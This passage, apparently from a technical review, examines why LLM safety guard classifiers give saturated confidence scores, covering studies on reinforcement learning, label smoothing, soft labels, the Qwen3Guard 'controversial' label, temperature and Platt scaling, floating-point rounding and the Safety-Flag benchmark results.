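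$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

Suppose 70% of the labels for an item are "unsafe", and the model earns a reward of 1 for matching a label and 0 otherwise. A model that answers "unsafe" 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, while one that always answers "unsafe" earns 0.70. The reward is therefore highest when the probability of "unsafe" is 1, even though the labels disagree, whereas cross-entropy loss is lowest when that probability is 0.7.

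In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open language models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset. The supervised version of each model learned to give the verdict directly, while the reinforcement learning version could write out its reasoning first. The table gives results on the remaining prompts. AUROC is the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, so an AUROC of 50% means that confidence carries no information about errors.

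| Training | Accuracy, % | ECE, % | AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 74.1 / 81.8 | 16.2 / 24.3 / 17.3 | 71.9 / 67.4 / 71.6 |
| Supervised | 83.7 / 87.5 / 88.1 | 3.5 / 5.3 / 3.9 | 78.0 / 83.8 / 83.4 |
| Reinforcement | 87.8 / 89.0 / 88.8 | 12.2 / 11.0 / 10.7 | 56.7 / 78.5 / 76.6 |
| Calibration-aware reinforcement | 88.6 / 89.6 / 88.5 | 8.7 / 7.1 / 7.1 | 77.9 / 83.8 / 77.2 |

Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the apparent improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) from reinforcement learning to higher accuracy, since the spread of confidence scores hardly changed. For an overconfident model, ECE is roughly average confidence minus accuracy, so it falls when accuracy rises even if confidence stays the same. The smallest model had an accuracy of 87.80% and an ECE of 12.20%. These add up to 100%, so its average confidence was about 1 and its ECE equaled its error rate.

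AUROC matters more for review, and the results on it were mixed. Reinforcement learning cut the smallest model's AUROC from 71.9% to 56.7%, little better than chance, but raised it for the two larger models. On XSTest, which the models had not trained on, AUROC fell to about 56% for the two smaller models and rose from 65.6% to 76.1% for the largest. So this kind of training can badly damage the ranking of errors, but it doesn't always.

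The models were already saturated before reinforcement learning. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each moderation prompt from the models before this training, and between 94.6% and 99.8% of the verdicts had a probability above 0.99. They conclude that reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated answers to favor. In a further test on commonsense questions, they penalized the smallest model for drifting away from its starting point. This kept the model close to its saturated starting point, so expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 24.4% to 23.1%.

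They argue that reinforcement learning would sharpen even a well-calibrated model, because a correct verdict with a probability of 0.7 still earns a reward and becomes more likely. The arithmetic above supports this argument, but they did not test it on a well-calibrated model.

### Verdicts after written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before its verdict, the score may also be extreme because the reasoning has already stated the answer and the last token only has to repeat it. Yaldiz and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning behind a confident verdict with reasoning the model had written for another message, where it reached the opposite verdict. On the moderation data, the three models switched their verdict in 100%, 92.4% and 96.9% of cases, and most of the new verdicts also had a probability close to 1.

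The borrowed reasoning was about a different message, so a model that checked it against the prompt should have become less certain. The score in such a guard mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to a verdict, which would explain the extreme scores Na found in the reasoning guard GuardReasoner-VL-3B.

The doubt may still exist at an earlier step. The overall probability of "unsafe" for a message x is an average over all the reasoning r that the model might write:

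$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid x, r)$$

If 70% of possible runs end in "unsafe" and 30% in "safe", the overall probability of "unsafe" is about 0.7. But a single run follows only one line of reasoning, and its score will be near 0 or 1. An operator can't tell from that run's confidence how another run might have ended.

The comparison of training methods cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the output format, because the supervised models gave no reasoning and the reinforcement-trained models could. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its results on the test set, which may overstate the performance of all the trained models.

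### Are fine-tuned guards more saturated than general-purpose models?

In two studies from 2026, fine-tuned models had better-calibrated scores than general-purpose models prompted to do the same job, which suggests that fine-tuning is not the main cause of saturation. All four guards in *Safety-Flag* had a lower average ECE than the general-purpose models. Supervised fine-tuning cut ECE by at least 12 points for each of Yaldiz and colleagues' models on the moderation data. It also cut ECE by 9 to 11 points on XSTest, so the gain was not limited to prompts like those in training. Ranking also improved in five of the six comparisons with the untrained models.

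The same loss can pull scores away from 0 and 1 or push them toward these extremes, depending on the balance between correct and wrong verdicts on the training examples. A general-purpose model that starts out nearly certain of everything makes many confident errors on these examples. Each error outweighs hundreds of correct verdicts, so fine-tuning first pulls the scores inward. The outward push takes over only when the errors have almost disappeared. Yaldiz and colleagues' supervised training consisted of about 80 small updates on 500 examples, so it may have ended before that point. The developer of a commercial guard can train it on a million examples, many of them synthetic and easy, and may not stop in time.

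Fine-tuning therefore explains why a guard that fits its training labels almost perfectly becomes overconfident on new messages, but not why the general-purpose models were saturated. Those models had already been through several kinds of training, and Yaldiz and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human preferences made calibration worse. A lower ECE also doesn't prove that a guard has a usable middle band of scores.

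The training objective may matter too. LLaDA-Guard, the best-calibrated guard in *Safety Reconstructed*, learns to reconstruct text given its safety class instead of predicting the class from the text. But Llama Guard 3, which predicts verdicts in the usual way, came within a point of LLaDA-Guard's average ECE, and the guards also differ in size and training data.

### Label smoothing and focal loss

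The most direct way to stop the outward push is to change the target. Label smoothing mixes each label with an even split over the K possible classes:

$$y' = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Label smoothing with two classes and α = 0.1 sets a target of 0.95 for harmful examples and 0.05 for harmless ones. For a harmful example, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds becomes p − 0.95, where p is the predicted probability of harm. The slope is zero at p = 0.95, so training stops pushing the score up once the log-odds reach about 2.9. The scores no longer reach 0.999, and expected calibration error (ECE) often improves.

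But every harmful example gets the same target of 0.95, whether it is a bomb recipe or an ambiguous joke. If a guard fitted these targets perfectly, its scores would cluster at 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1, and a review band from 0.10 to 0.90 would be as empty as before.

Smoothing can also make the ranking of errors worse. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers with several methods known to improve calibration and measured the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). The table gives their AURC values, multiplied by 1,000, on a dataset of small photographs. Lower values are better.

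| Network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 9.9 | 24.5 | 10.7 |
| WideResNet | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.9 |
| DenseNet | 6.2 | 19.4 | 7.2 |
| ConvMixer | 8.3 | 18.5 | 9.6 |

With label smoothing, AURC at least doubled for every network. A review team using these confidence scores would have found fewer errors for the same work. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), found the same kind of harm on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset with 1,000 classes.

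*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) explains the damage by comparing the slopes of the two losses. Two training messages illustrate the argument. Both have log-odds of 3, a score of 0.953, but one is harmful and the other is a harmless message that the guard has misjudged.

| | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels, α = 0.1 |
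|---|---|---|
| Push on the harmful message | up by 0.047 | down by 0.003 |
| Push on the misjudged harmless message | down by 0.953 | down by 0.903 |
| Rate at which the two separate | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Smoothing holds back the correct verdict and goes easier on the wrong one. Xia and colleagues express this through the largest of the raw values that a model gives to the classes, which belongs to its verdict. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing changes the slope for that value by

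$$\alpha\,(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where P_error is the true probability that the verdict is wrong. The more likely a verdict is to be right, the more smoothing suppresses it. In a model that fits all cases equally well, the order would survive, because every target shrinks by the same rule. Real models fit some cases much better than others, and confident verdicts on the poorly fitted ones escape most of the suppression.

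Their experiments support this. They mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects, which the model had not trained on, and counted the errors among the most confident 10% of verdicts (9,088). A network trained on ordinary labels got 168 wrong. Training with α = 0.1 raised that to 470, and α = 0.3 raised it to 905, with most of the extra errors on the sketches.

Xia and colleagues trained small networks to tell positive from negative film reviews, a two-class text task that is closer to moderation. The smoothed version made fewer errors overall but had a worse AURC. The effect was weaker on two datasets of customer records, perhaps because those were easier to fit. None of these networks is a language model of the size used for guards, but the explanation depends only on the loss, so it should carry over.

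They also tested logit normalisation as a fix. It divides a model's raw values by their overall size before taking the largest as its confidence. This recovered most of the lost ranking in image models with many classes, but it cannot do so for a guard with two labels. Xia and colleagues' version first subtracts the average from the raw values, so a gap of d between the two answers becomes +d/2 and −d/2. Dividing these by their size cancels d, so every case gets the same confidence.

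Focal loss slows the outward push without giving it a finite stopping point. It multiplies the ordinary loss by a factor that shrinks as the example becomes easier:

$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-q)^{\gamma}\,\ln q$$

where q is the probability given to the correct label. With γ = 2, a common setting, the push on an example at 0.5 is 60% of its usual strength, but at 0.99 it is more than 3,000 times weaker. On separable data the log-odds of a single example still grow without limit, about a third as fast on a logarithmic scale. Zhu and colleagues found focal loss slightly worse than cross-entropy for all four networks, although for ResNet110 and ConvMixer the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. It does much less harm to the ranking than label smoothing, but in these tests it did not help review either.

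Two other changes to training look more promising, and neither needs new labels. Zhu and colleagues trained image models to reach "flat minima", settings of the weights around which the loss changes little, and improved both calibration and error detection. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give consistent scores to paraphrases of the same text, and their calibration improved too.

Yaldiz and colleagues' own remedy is to exclude the verdict token from the reinforcement learning and train it separately with cross-entropy. The target is 1 as usual when the model's verdict is correct, and an even split between the labels when it is wrong. Smoothing softens every label equally, whereas this method softens the targets only for wrong verdicts.

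They report ECE reductions of up to 9 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. In their main comparison, the largest reduction is 8.4 points, on commonsense questions, and the reductions on the two moderation datasets range from 3.3 to 7.1 points. Accuracy stayed about the same, and AUROC rose in all six moderation comparisons, by 21 points for the smallest model on OpenAI's data and by less than one point for the largest. For review, the AUROC gains are better evidence than the drop in ECE, which depends on how much weight the training gives to the verdict token. With five times the weight, the smallest model's ECE on the commonsense questions fell to 4.3%, about 20 points below ordinary reinforcement learning. But on a second set of questions, which the model had not trained on, the heavier weight raised ECE from 5.3% to 9.6%.

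The method still causes some overconfidence. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a group of messages that it cannot tell apart. The average target for its chosen verdict is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9, which is 10 points too high. In general, the excess is half the error rate. On OpenAI's data, where error rates were 10% to 12%, the measured ECEs of 7% to 9% lie between half the error rate, which is the ideal for this method, and the full error rate, which is the ECE of a saturated model.

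### Soft labels from annotator disagreement

A soft label uses the share of annotators who called an item harmful as its target. If seven of ten did, the target is 0.7, and training stops pushing the score up once it reaches 0.7. Clear cases keep targets near 0 or 1. This trains the guard to score borderline messages differently from obvious ones, which smoothing cannot do.

Developers can keep their existing loss function and train on each annotator's vote as a separate example, instead of on the majority vote. This gives the same average gradient as training on the share of annotators who chose each label. Estimating that share precisely takes many votes per example, which is expensive. With three annotators, the share can take only four values, and with five, its standard error is about 0.2 when the true share is 0.7. Votes from several language models cost less, but related models may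 agree with each other where people would not.

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) treats disagreement as a prediction target alongside toxicity. This separates two cases that a single score of 0.5 cannot distinguish. People may disagree about the message, or the model may not have learned enough to judge it. Adding reviewers will not settle a disagreement without a clearer policy, but one careful reviewer may settle a case the model has not learned to judge. Soft labels train a guard to reflect only disagreement. It can still give an unfamiliar message an extreme score, because its training data included no target for being cautious about that message.

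### Intermediate labels

Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy being applied. The team had few such examples in its human or synthetic data, so it used models to assign the label. It split the training data in half and trained a strict and a loose model on each half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then classified the half it was not trained on, and the team labeled an example controversial when the two models disagreed.

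In theory, this picks out items in a middle band of scores. Doubling the share of safe examples should lower a well-calibrated model's log-odds by ln 2, or 0.69. The verdict would then change only for items whose log-odds started between 0 and 0.69, or scores from 0.50 to 0.67. The label therefore marks items near a boundary between classes, which are not necessarily the ones people disagree about. The technical report is also inconsistent about the recipe. It states that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but describes the strict models as the ones trained with extra safe examples.

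An operator can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the choice can change F1 substantially. The largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on ToxicChat's prompts, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis prompts. The headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each dataset, and either mode alone averages about 86. An operator who does not know in advance which mode suits their traffic has good reason to send controversial items to a person.

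Many harmful items can fall under the middle label, "controversial". *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a rival guard for Chinese, tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on the paper's own benchmark. In the first group of harm categories, average F1 was 76 in strict mode and 49 in loose mode. If neither mode raised any false alarms, the model would have caught about 62% of the harmful items in strict mode and 33% in loose mode, so nearly three in ten would be labelled controversial. A review team would want to see those items, provided the label didn't also cover too many harmless ones.

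A third label does not remove saturation, however. The guard is also trained on hard labels for "controversial", so its scores for that label can end up close to 1 too. The operator gets a review queue whose size depends on how the developer mixed the training data. If the queue holds 5,000 messages and the reviewers can check only 2,000, they need a way to rank the messages, which saturated scores may not provide.

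The usual two-label score is misleading for a guard that also has a "controversial" label. Suppose the guard gives "controversial" a probability of 0.98, "unsafe" 0.019 and "safe" 0.001. Ignoring the middle label and normalising the other two gives an unsafe score of 0.95, and swapping the two small probabilities gives 0.05. The guard's verdict was "controversial" in both cases, but a system that blocked messages scoring above 0.9 and allowed those below 0.1 would send neither to review.

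Aegis-Guard's training data include a middle label, "Needs Caution," which the defensive version of the model treats as unsafe and the permissive version treats as safe. Which version is better calibrated depends on the dataset. On OpenAI's moderation prompts, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 15.7% for the permissive version and 30.2% for the defensive one. On the Aegis prompts, the permissive version had the higher ECE, at 22.6% compared with 16.4%. An operator has to choose one of the two, and neither version's output identifies the messages that annotators had marked as needing caution.

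## Does temperature scaling restore a usable middle band?

Temperature scaling is the easiest way to fix saturated scores. An operator divides every log-odds by one fitted number, without changing the guard. This can bring many scores back between 0.10 and 0.90, and it often makes the probabilities far more accurate. But it keeps the cases in the same order, so it adds no information about which verdicts are wrong.

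### Dividing the log-odds

With z for the log-odds behind a score, temperature scaling replaces the score with

$$p_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The table shows three confident verdicts after scaling with T = 6.

| Log-odds | Original score | Log-odds divided by 6 | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
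| 8 | 0.9997 | 1.33 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.9999997 | 2.50 | 0.92 |

A system that blocks messages scoring 0.90 or higher would block all three based on their original scores. After scaling, it would block only the last and send the other two to review.

Guo and colleagues, who introduced the method for calibration, choose T on labelled cases held back from training. They pick the value that minimises the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same loss that fine-tuning uses. Setting its slope with respect to 1/T to zero gives the condition that the best temperature meets:

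$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_{T,i} - y_i)\,z_i = 0$$

The fit weights each gap between score and label by the verdict's log-odds, so confident errors dominate it. A wrong verdict with log-odds of 15 adds 15 to the total loss at a temperature of T = 1 and 2.6 at T = 6. A correct verdict with the same log-odds adds almost nothing at T = 1 and 0.08 at T = 6. For verdicts this confident, T = 6 therefore gives a lower total loss than T = 1 if more than about one in 160 is wrong.

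Fitting T takes a fraction of a second, but the choice of data matters. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, the calibration guide for a widely used Python library, advises against reusing the classifier's training cases. A classifier does better on those than on new ones, so the fitted scores would be too close to 0 and 1. The calibration cases must also include some errors. If every verdict is correct, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and the rescaled scores become more extreme than the originals. The same problem occurs in training when the data are separable. A guard that errs on one message in 200 would often make no errors in a random sample of 100.

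With adequate data, temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error by adjusting a single number. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. On a two-class task with film reviews, which is closer to moderation, ECE fell from 6.6% to 1.8%.

### Why the order of cases does not change

For any positive T, the scaled score is a strictly increasing function of the log-odds, so scaling preserves the ranking of messages, including ties. The 500 highest-scoring messages before scaling are therefore the 500 highest-scoring after it, and the same holds for any other range of ranks.

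Temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged. The confidence of a two-class verdict depends only on the absolute value of z, and dividing by T keeps those values in the same order. An operator who sends reviewers the 2,000 messages with scores closest to 0.5 will send the same 2,000 at every temperature. The risk–coverage curve and its AURC also stay the same.

Verdicts at a cutoff of 0.5 don't change either. *Guarding the Meaning* gives the proof in one line:

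$$p \ge 0.5 \iff z \ge 0 \iff \frac{z}{T} \ge 0 \iff p_T \ge 0.5$$

Temperature scaling changes which messages fall between two fixed probabilities, but an operator with access to the log-odds could send exactly the same messages to review by moving the thresholds instead. A scaled score of τ corresponds to original log-odds of T × ln(τ / (1 − τ)). With T = 6, a review band from 0.10 to 0.90 covers original log-odds from −13.2 to 13.2, or original scores from about 0.000002 to 0.999998.

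The argument about confidence does not extend to guards with three or more labels, because scaling can change which of two messages has the higher confidence. Suppose one message's top label leads the other two by 1 and 20 in raw value, while another message's top label leads both by 1.8. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75 at T = 1, but 0.54 and 0.42 at T = 5, so the second message becomes the less certain one. For a guard with a "controversial" label, scaling can therefore change the review queue, for better or worse.

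Temperature scaling is most useful when an operator chooses thresholds by what the probabilities mean. If a missed violation costs C_miss and a wrongful block costs C_block, blocking is the cheaper of the two automatic decisions when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

An operator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrongful block should block content that scores 0.10 or higher, if a score of 0.10 means a 10% chance of harm. Calibrated scores also let the operator forecast how much harm will get through. They make it easier to keep the same thresholds after replacing a guard, or to pass uncertain cases from one guard to another.

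### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling assumes that the guard's cutoff is already in the right place. A message with log-odds of 0 keeps a score of 0.5 whatever T is. Platt scaling, an older method, adds a constant that can move the cutoff:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. Platt scaling works best, according to scikit-learn, when the classifier's outputs follow a normal distribution with the same variance in each class. A short calculation shows why. Let the log-odds average μ₁ for harmful messages and μ₀ for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of s in both groups, and let π be the share of harmful messages. Bayes' rule then gives the true log-odds of harm as exactly az + b, with

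$$a = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{s^2}, \qquad b = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \frac{\mu_1^2 - \mu_0^2}{2s^2}$$

Suppose a guard's log-odds average 12 for harmful messages and −12 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group. If half of the messages are harmful, the constant term b is 0, and a temperature of about 2.7 calibrates the guard perfectly. A message with raw log-odds of 12 then gets a score of 0.99. If only 1% of messages are harmful, b is −4.6 and the correct score for the same message is 0.48. No temperature can produce that score, because temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it.

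The constant also helps a guard that errs mostly in one direction, as the original Llama Guard did on the WildGuardMix prompts, where it flagged 2.4% of harmless prompts and missed 60.9% of harmful ones. At those rates, in a mix of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, it would call 1,585 safe, of which 609 (38%) would be harmful. It would flag the other 415, of which 391 (94%) would be harmful. For simplicity, suppose every verdict has log-odds of 10 or −10.

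| | Share truly harmful | Score after temperature scaling | Score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts called safe | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Prompts called unsafe | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Temperature scaling gives both verdicts the same confidence, 0.68, which matches the guard's overall accuracy. The usual, confidence-based ECE would therefore be 0, even though the unsafe score for each verdict is wrong. Platt scaling corrects both scores, but a review band from 0.10 to 0.90 would then contain all 1,585 prompts that the guard called safe (79% of the traffic), all with the same score.

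Platt scaling with a positive slope a doesn't change the order of messages by unsafe score, but it can change which scores are closest to 0.5. If one message has log-odds of 2 and another −3, the first is less certain. Adding 1 to both gives 3 and −2, so the second now comes first in a queue sorted by uncertainty. The new queue will contain more useful cases if the guard's original cutoff was badly placed.

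Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that comes closest to the labels in squared error, without assuming a straight line. Suppose six calibration messages, from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are out of order, so the method pools those two messages and assigns both a score of 0.5. The fitted scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

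This small example also shows that isotonic regression has two drawbacks for review. It creates ties, which can remove distinctions in the original scores. It also outputs exactly 0 or 1 when all the cases in the lowest or highest group have the same label, which brings saturation back. scikit-learn recommends it only with more than about 1,000 calibration cases, because it easily overfits smaller samples. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it did slightly better than temperature scaling on film reviews, with an ECE of 1.7% against 1.8%, but worse on most image tasks.

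### Compressed and missing information

Whether recalibration can help depends on what the scores still contain. The split of the Brier score into reliability (calibration error) and resolution makes this measurable. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved that the calibration part of the loss is exactly what the best possible function g of the score could remove:

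$$\text{reliability} = \text{Brier}(f) - \min_{g}\,\text{Brier}(g \circ f)$$

Here f is the original classifier and g ∘ f is the classifier after recalibration. The loss that remains is called refinement error. For the Brier score, it equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus resolution, where ȳ is the share of harmful cases. The four invented classifiers in the first section, which all scored the same six cases, show the difference.

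| Classifier | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Best Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks well, badly calibrated | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Calibrated, no ranking | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Saturated, two errors | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The first classifier's scores are compressed between 0.94 and 0.99, but they still contain all the information. A function that rises from 0 to 1 at 0.965 recovers it. Temperature scaling could not do this, because it would leave all six scores above 0.5.

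The saturated classifier's scores leave out most of the information about which cases are harmful. Two of the three cases scored 1 are harmful, as is one of the three scored 0. The best recalibration replaces 1 with 0.67 and 0 with 0.33, which match the rates of harm in the two groups. This puts all six cases in the middle band, so a reviewer would have to check all of them.

If every score in a real dataset is distinct, an unrestricted g could map each score to its label and make any classifier look perfect. Berta and colleagues therefore estimate the split with simple families of functions. They recommend using the loss that remains after temperature scaling to estimate refinement error and to decide when to stop training. In their experiments, calibration and refinement were best at different points in training, and choosing the version with the lowest loss after scaling gave better final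 results. A guard developer could choose a checkpoint the same way and then recalibrate it.

The saturated classifier in the workload example had 98,350 messages in its bottom group, 250 of them harmful. Recalibration could raise their average score from 0.0001 to the correct 0.0025, which would make the operator's forecast of missed harm accurate. But if the messages all have the same log-odds, they will all get the same new score, still far below any sensible review band.

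Even with an ideal T, temperature scaling can also fail on ambiguous messages. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) covers classifiers that fit every training label with high confidence and whose outputs change little around each training example. Where two classes overlap, the true probability of each may be one half, but the classifier is still confident because it has learned whichever label each nearby example happened to have. Chidambaram and Ge prove that temperature scaling leaves a large calibration error in such regions, even if the person choosing T knows the true probabilities.

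Their theorem concerns tasks with many classes, where a high temperature spreads the probability over all k classes instead of the two plausible ones. With only two classes, spreading it evenly gives the right probabilities where the classes overlap. A guard still has a problem because the same temperature also applies to the clear cases. Suppose half of its messages are clear cases that it always gets right, the other half are toss-ups, and every verdict has log-odds of 12 or −12. The best temperature is 10.9, which gives every verdict a confidence of 0.75, when the clear cases should be near 1 and the toss-ups at 0.5. In Chidambaram and Ge's simulations with two overlapping clouds of points, calibration after scaling got worse as the overlap grew.

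They had more success with Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples and their labels in the same proportions. When they added wrong labels to image datasets, Mixup gave much better calibration than ordinary training. This supports dealing with ambiguity during training, as soft labels also do, instead of correcting the scores afterwards.

### Scores that the computer rounds to 1

Rounding can also erase information after the guard has computed it. Floating-point numbers are spaced more and more finely near 0, but their spacing just below 1 is fixed. When the log-odds z is large, the score is about e^(−z) below 1, and once that distance is less than half the spacing, the computer stores the score as exactly 1. In 32-bit precision, half the spacing is 2⁻²⁵, so this happens when z exceeds 25 ln 2, or about 17.3.

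| Number format | Largest score below 1 | Scores become exactly 1 above log-odds of |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.99999994 | 17.3 |
| Half precision (16-bit) | 0.9995 | 8.3 |
| bfloat16 (16-bit, wider range) | 0.996 | 6.2 |

Guards often run in the 16-bit formats to save memory. *Guarding the Meaning* used half precision for Llama Guard and bfloat16 for ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian. If software also stores the final score in bfloat16, log-odds of 8 and 15 both give a score of 1. Temperature scaling would have turned the original log-odds into 0.79 and 0.92, but it can't separate two scores that have both been rounded to 1. Scores below 1 also lose precision, because bfloat16 has only about 25 distinct values between 0.9 and 1.

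Scores near 0 keep their resolution, remaining distinct from 0 down to log-odds of about −17 in half precision and below −80 in the other two formats. If the operator stores the unsafe probability, ties occur among the messages the guard rates most likely to be harmful. Storing the safe probability instead moves the ties to the messages it rates most likely to be harmless, so the scores can't be used to rank any harmful messages the guard missed there. Rounding scores to a few decimals for a log or dashboard loses information at both ends. At four decimals, for example, every score below 0.00005 becomes 0.

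Recalibration software has to convert stored probabilities back to log-odds, and the log-odds of an exact 1 are infinite. scikit-learn avoids this by adding a tiny constant before taking logarithms. With a constant of 10⁻¹⁵, every score of exactly 1 would get log-odds of about 35, whether the true log-odds were 18 or 30. These artificial values can distort the fitted temperature because large log-odds have the most influence on the fit.

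Storing the log-odds instead of the score avoids the loss. Even bfloat16 can represent log-odds between 8 and 16 in steps of 0.06. The software should compute the difference between the two raw values in 32-bit precision where possible. If the model has already rounded those raw values to bfloat16, values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, and some ties will remain.

### Temperatures fitted to real guards

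*Guarding the Meaning* fitted temperatures to six guard models and tested the models on responses from BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels. It searched for temperatures only up to 5.

| Guard | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 5.0 | 28.7% | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 5.0 | 25.6% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 5.0 | 48.4% | 32.2% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 5.0 | 48.4% | 38.5% |
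| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 1.13 | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 0.96 | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Four of the six guards reached the temperature limit, so a higher temperature would probably have lowered their ECE further. The larger Llama Guard was right 72% of the time but, judging by its ECE, still had an average confidence of about 90% after scaling. No temperature could have fully calibrated ShieldGemma, because it was right less than half the time and the confidence of a two-class verdict can't fall below 0.5. Granite Guardian needed almost no correction, so saturated scores aren't inevitable in a fine-tuned guard. For its smaller version, the fitted temperature made ECE slightly worse.

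Scaling also worked well with the paper's paraphrase training. For the two Llama Guard models, the combination brought ECE down to about 12%, with temperatures of 2.8 and 3.2. For the larger Granite Guardian, paraphrase training raised ECE to 13.0%, but a temperature of 0.57 then cut it to 4.5%. A temperature below 1 means the guard had become underconfident, so better calibration moved its scores towards 0 and 1 and left fewer cases in a fixed review band.

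The paraphrase tests checked whether any rewording of a response with the same meaning changed the larger Llama Guard's verdict. This happened for 59.1% of the responses it had classified as unsafe and 0.5% of those it had classified as safe. Scaling changed neither rate, but in the middle band, where safety scores fall between 0.25 and 0.75, the rate fell from 83.3% before scaling to 32.3% after.

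Temperature scaling did not make the guard more consistent. With T = 5, the middle band's upper limit of 0.75 corresponds to an original score of 0.996, so many responses that the guard had confidently and consistently labeled safe moved into the band. This made the band larger but its typical case less doubtful, so reviewers working through it in random order would find fewer errors per hour than in the old, narrow band.

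Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling on three Llama Guard models, using only 100 labelled cases from the training split of the dataset they tested on. They also capped the temperature T at 5.

| Guard | ECE on prompts, before and after | ECE on responses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% → 19.9% | 14.2% → 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% → 19.9% | 12.8% → 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% → 16.4% | 11.1% → 8.6% |

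Every figure improved, but none of the prompt results came close to the 1–2% that Guo and colleagues often reached with images. Temperatures fitted on a different dataset helped even less. The limit on T may explain part of the remaining error, and the guards' tendency to answer "safe" probably explains some of it too, since it makes their "safe" verdicts much less reliable than their "unsafe" ones.

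### Calibration and review in Safety-Flag

The most complete test is *Safety-Flag*, which Yibo Hu of the Illinois Institute of Technology published in July 2026. Hu took 198 to 200 items from each of seven safety datasets, about half of them harmful, and reduced every label to "flag" or "do not flag". The items include jailbreak prompts, statements about minorities and descriptions of immoral acts. As a check on the labels, two language models from different companies relabelled 150 of the items. Their agreement with the dataset labels was 0.89 and 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

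Six general-purpose language models judged every item by choosing between two lettered options, and Hu calculated scores from the probabilities of the two letters. Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the items, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The last three columns give the error rate on the items handled automatically when reviewers take none of the items, the least confident fifth, or the least confident half.

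| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | Errors, none reviewed | A fifth reviewed | Half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
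| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and changed no verdicts. It also kept the items in the same order, so the three review columns are the same with and without scaling.

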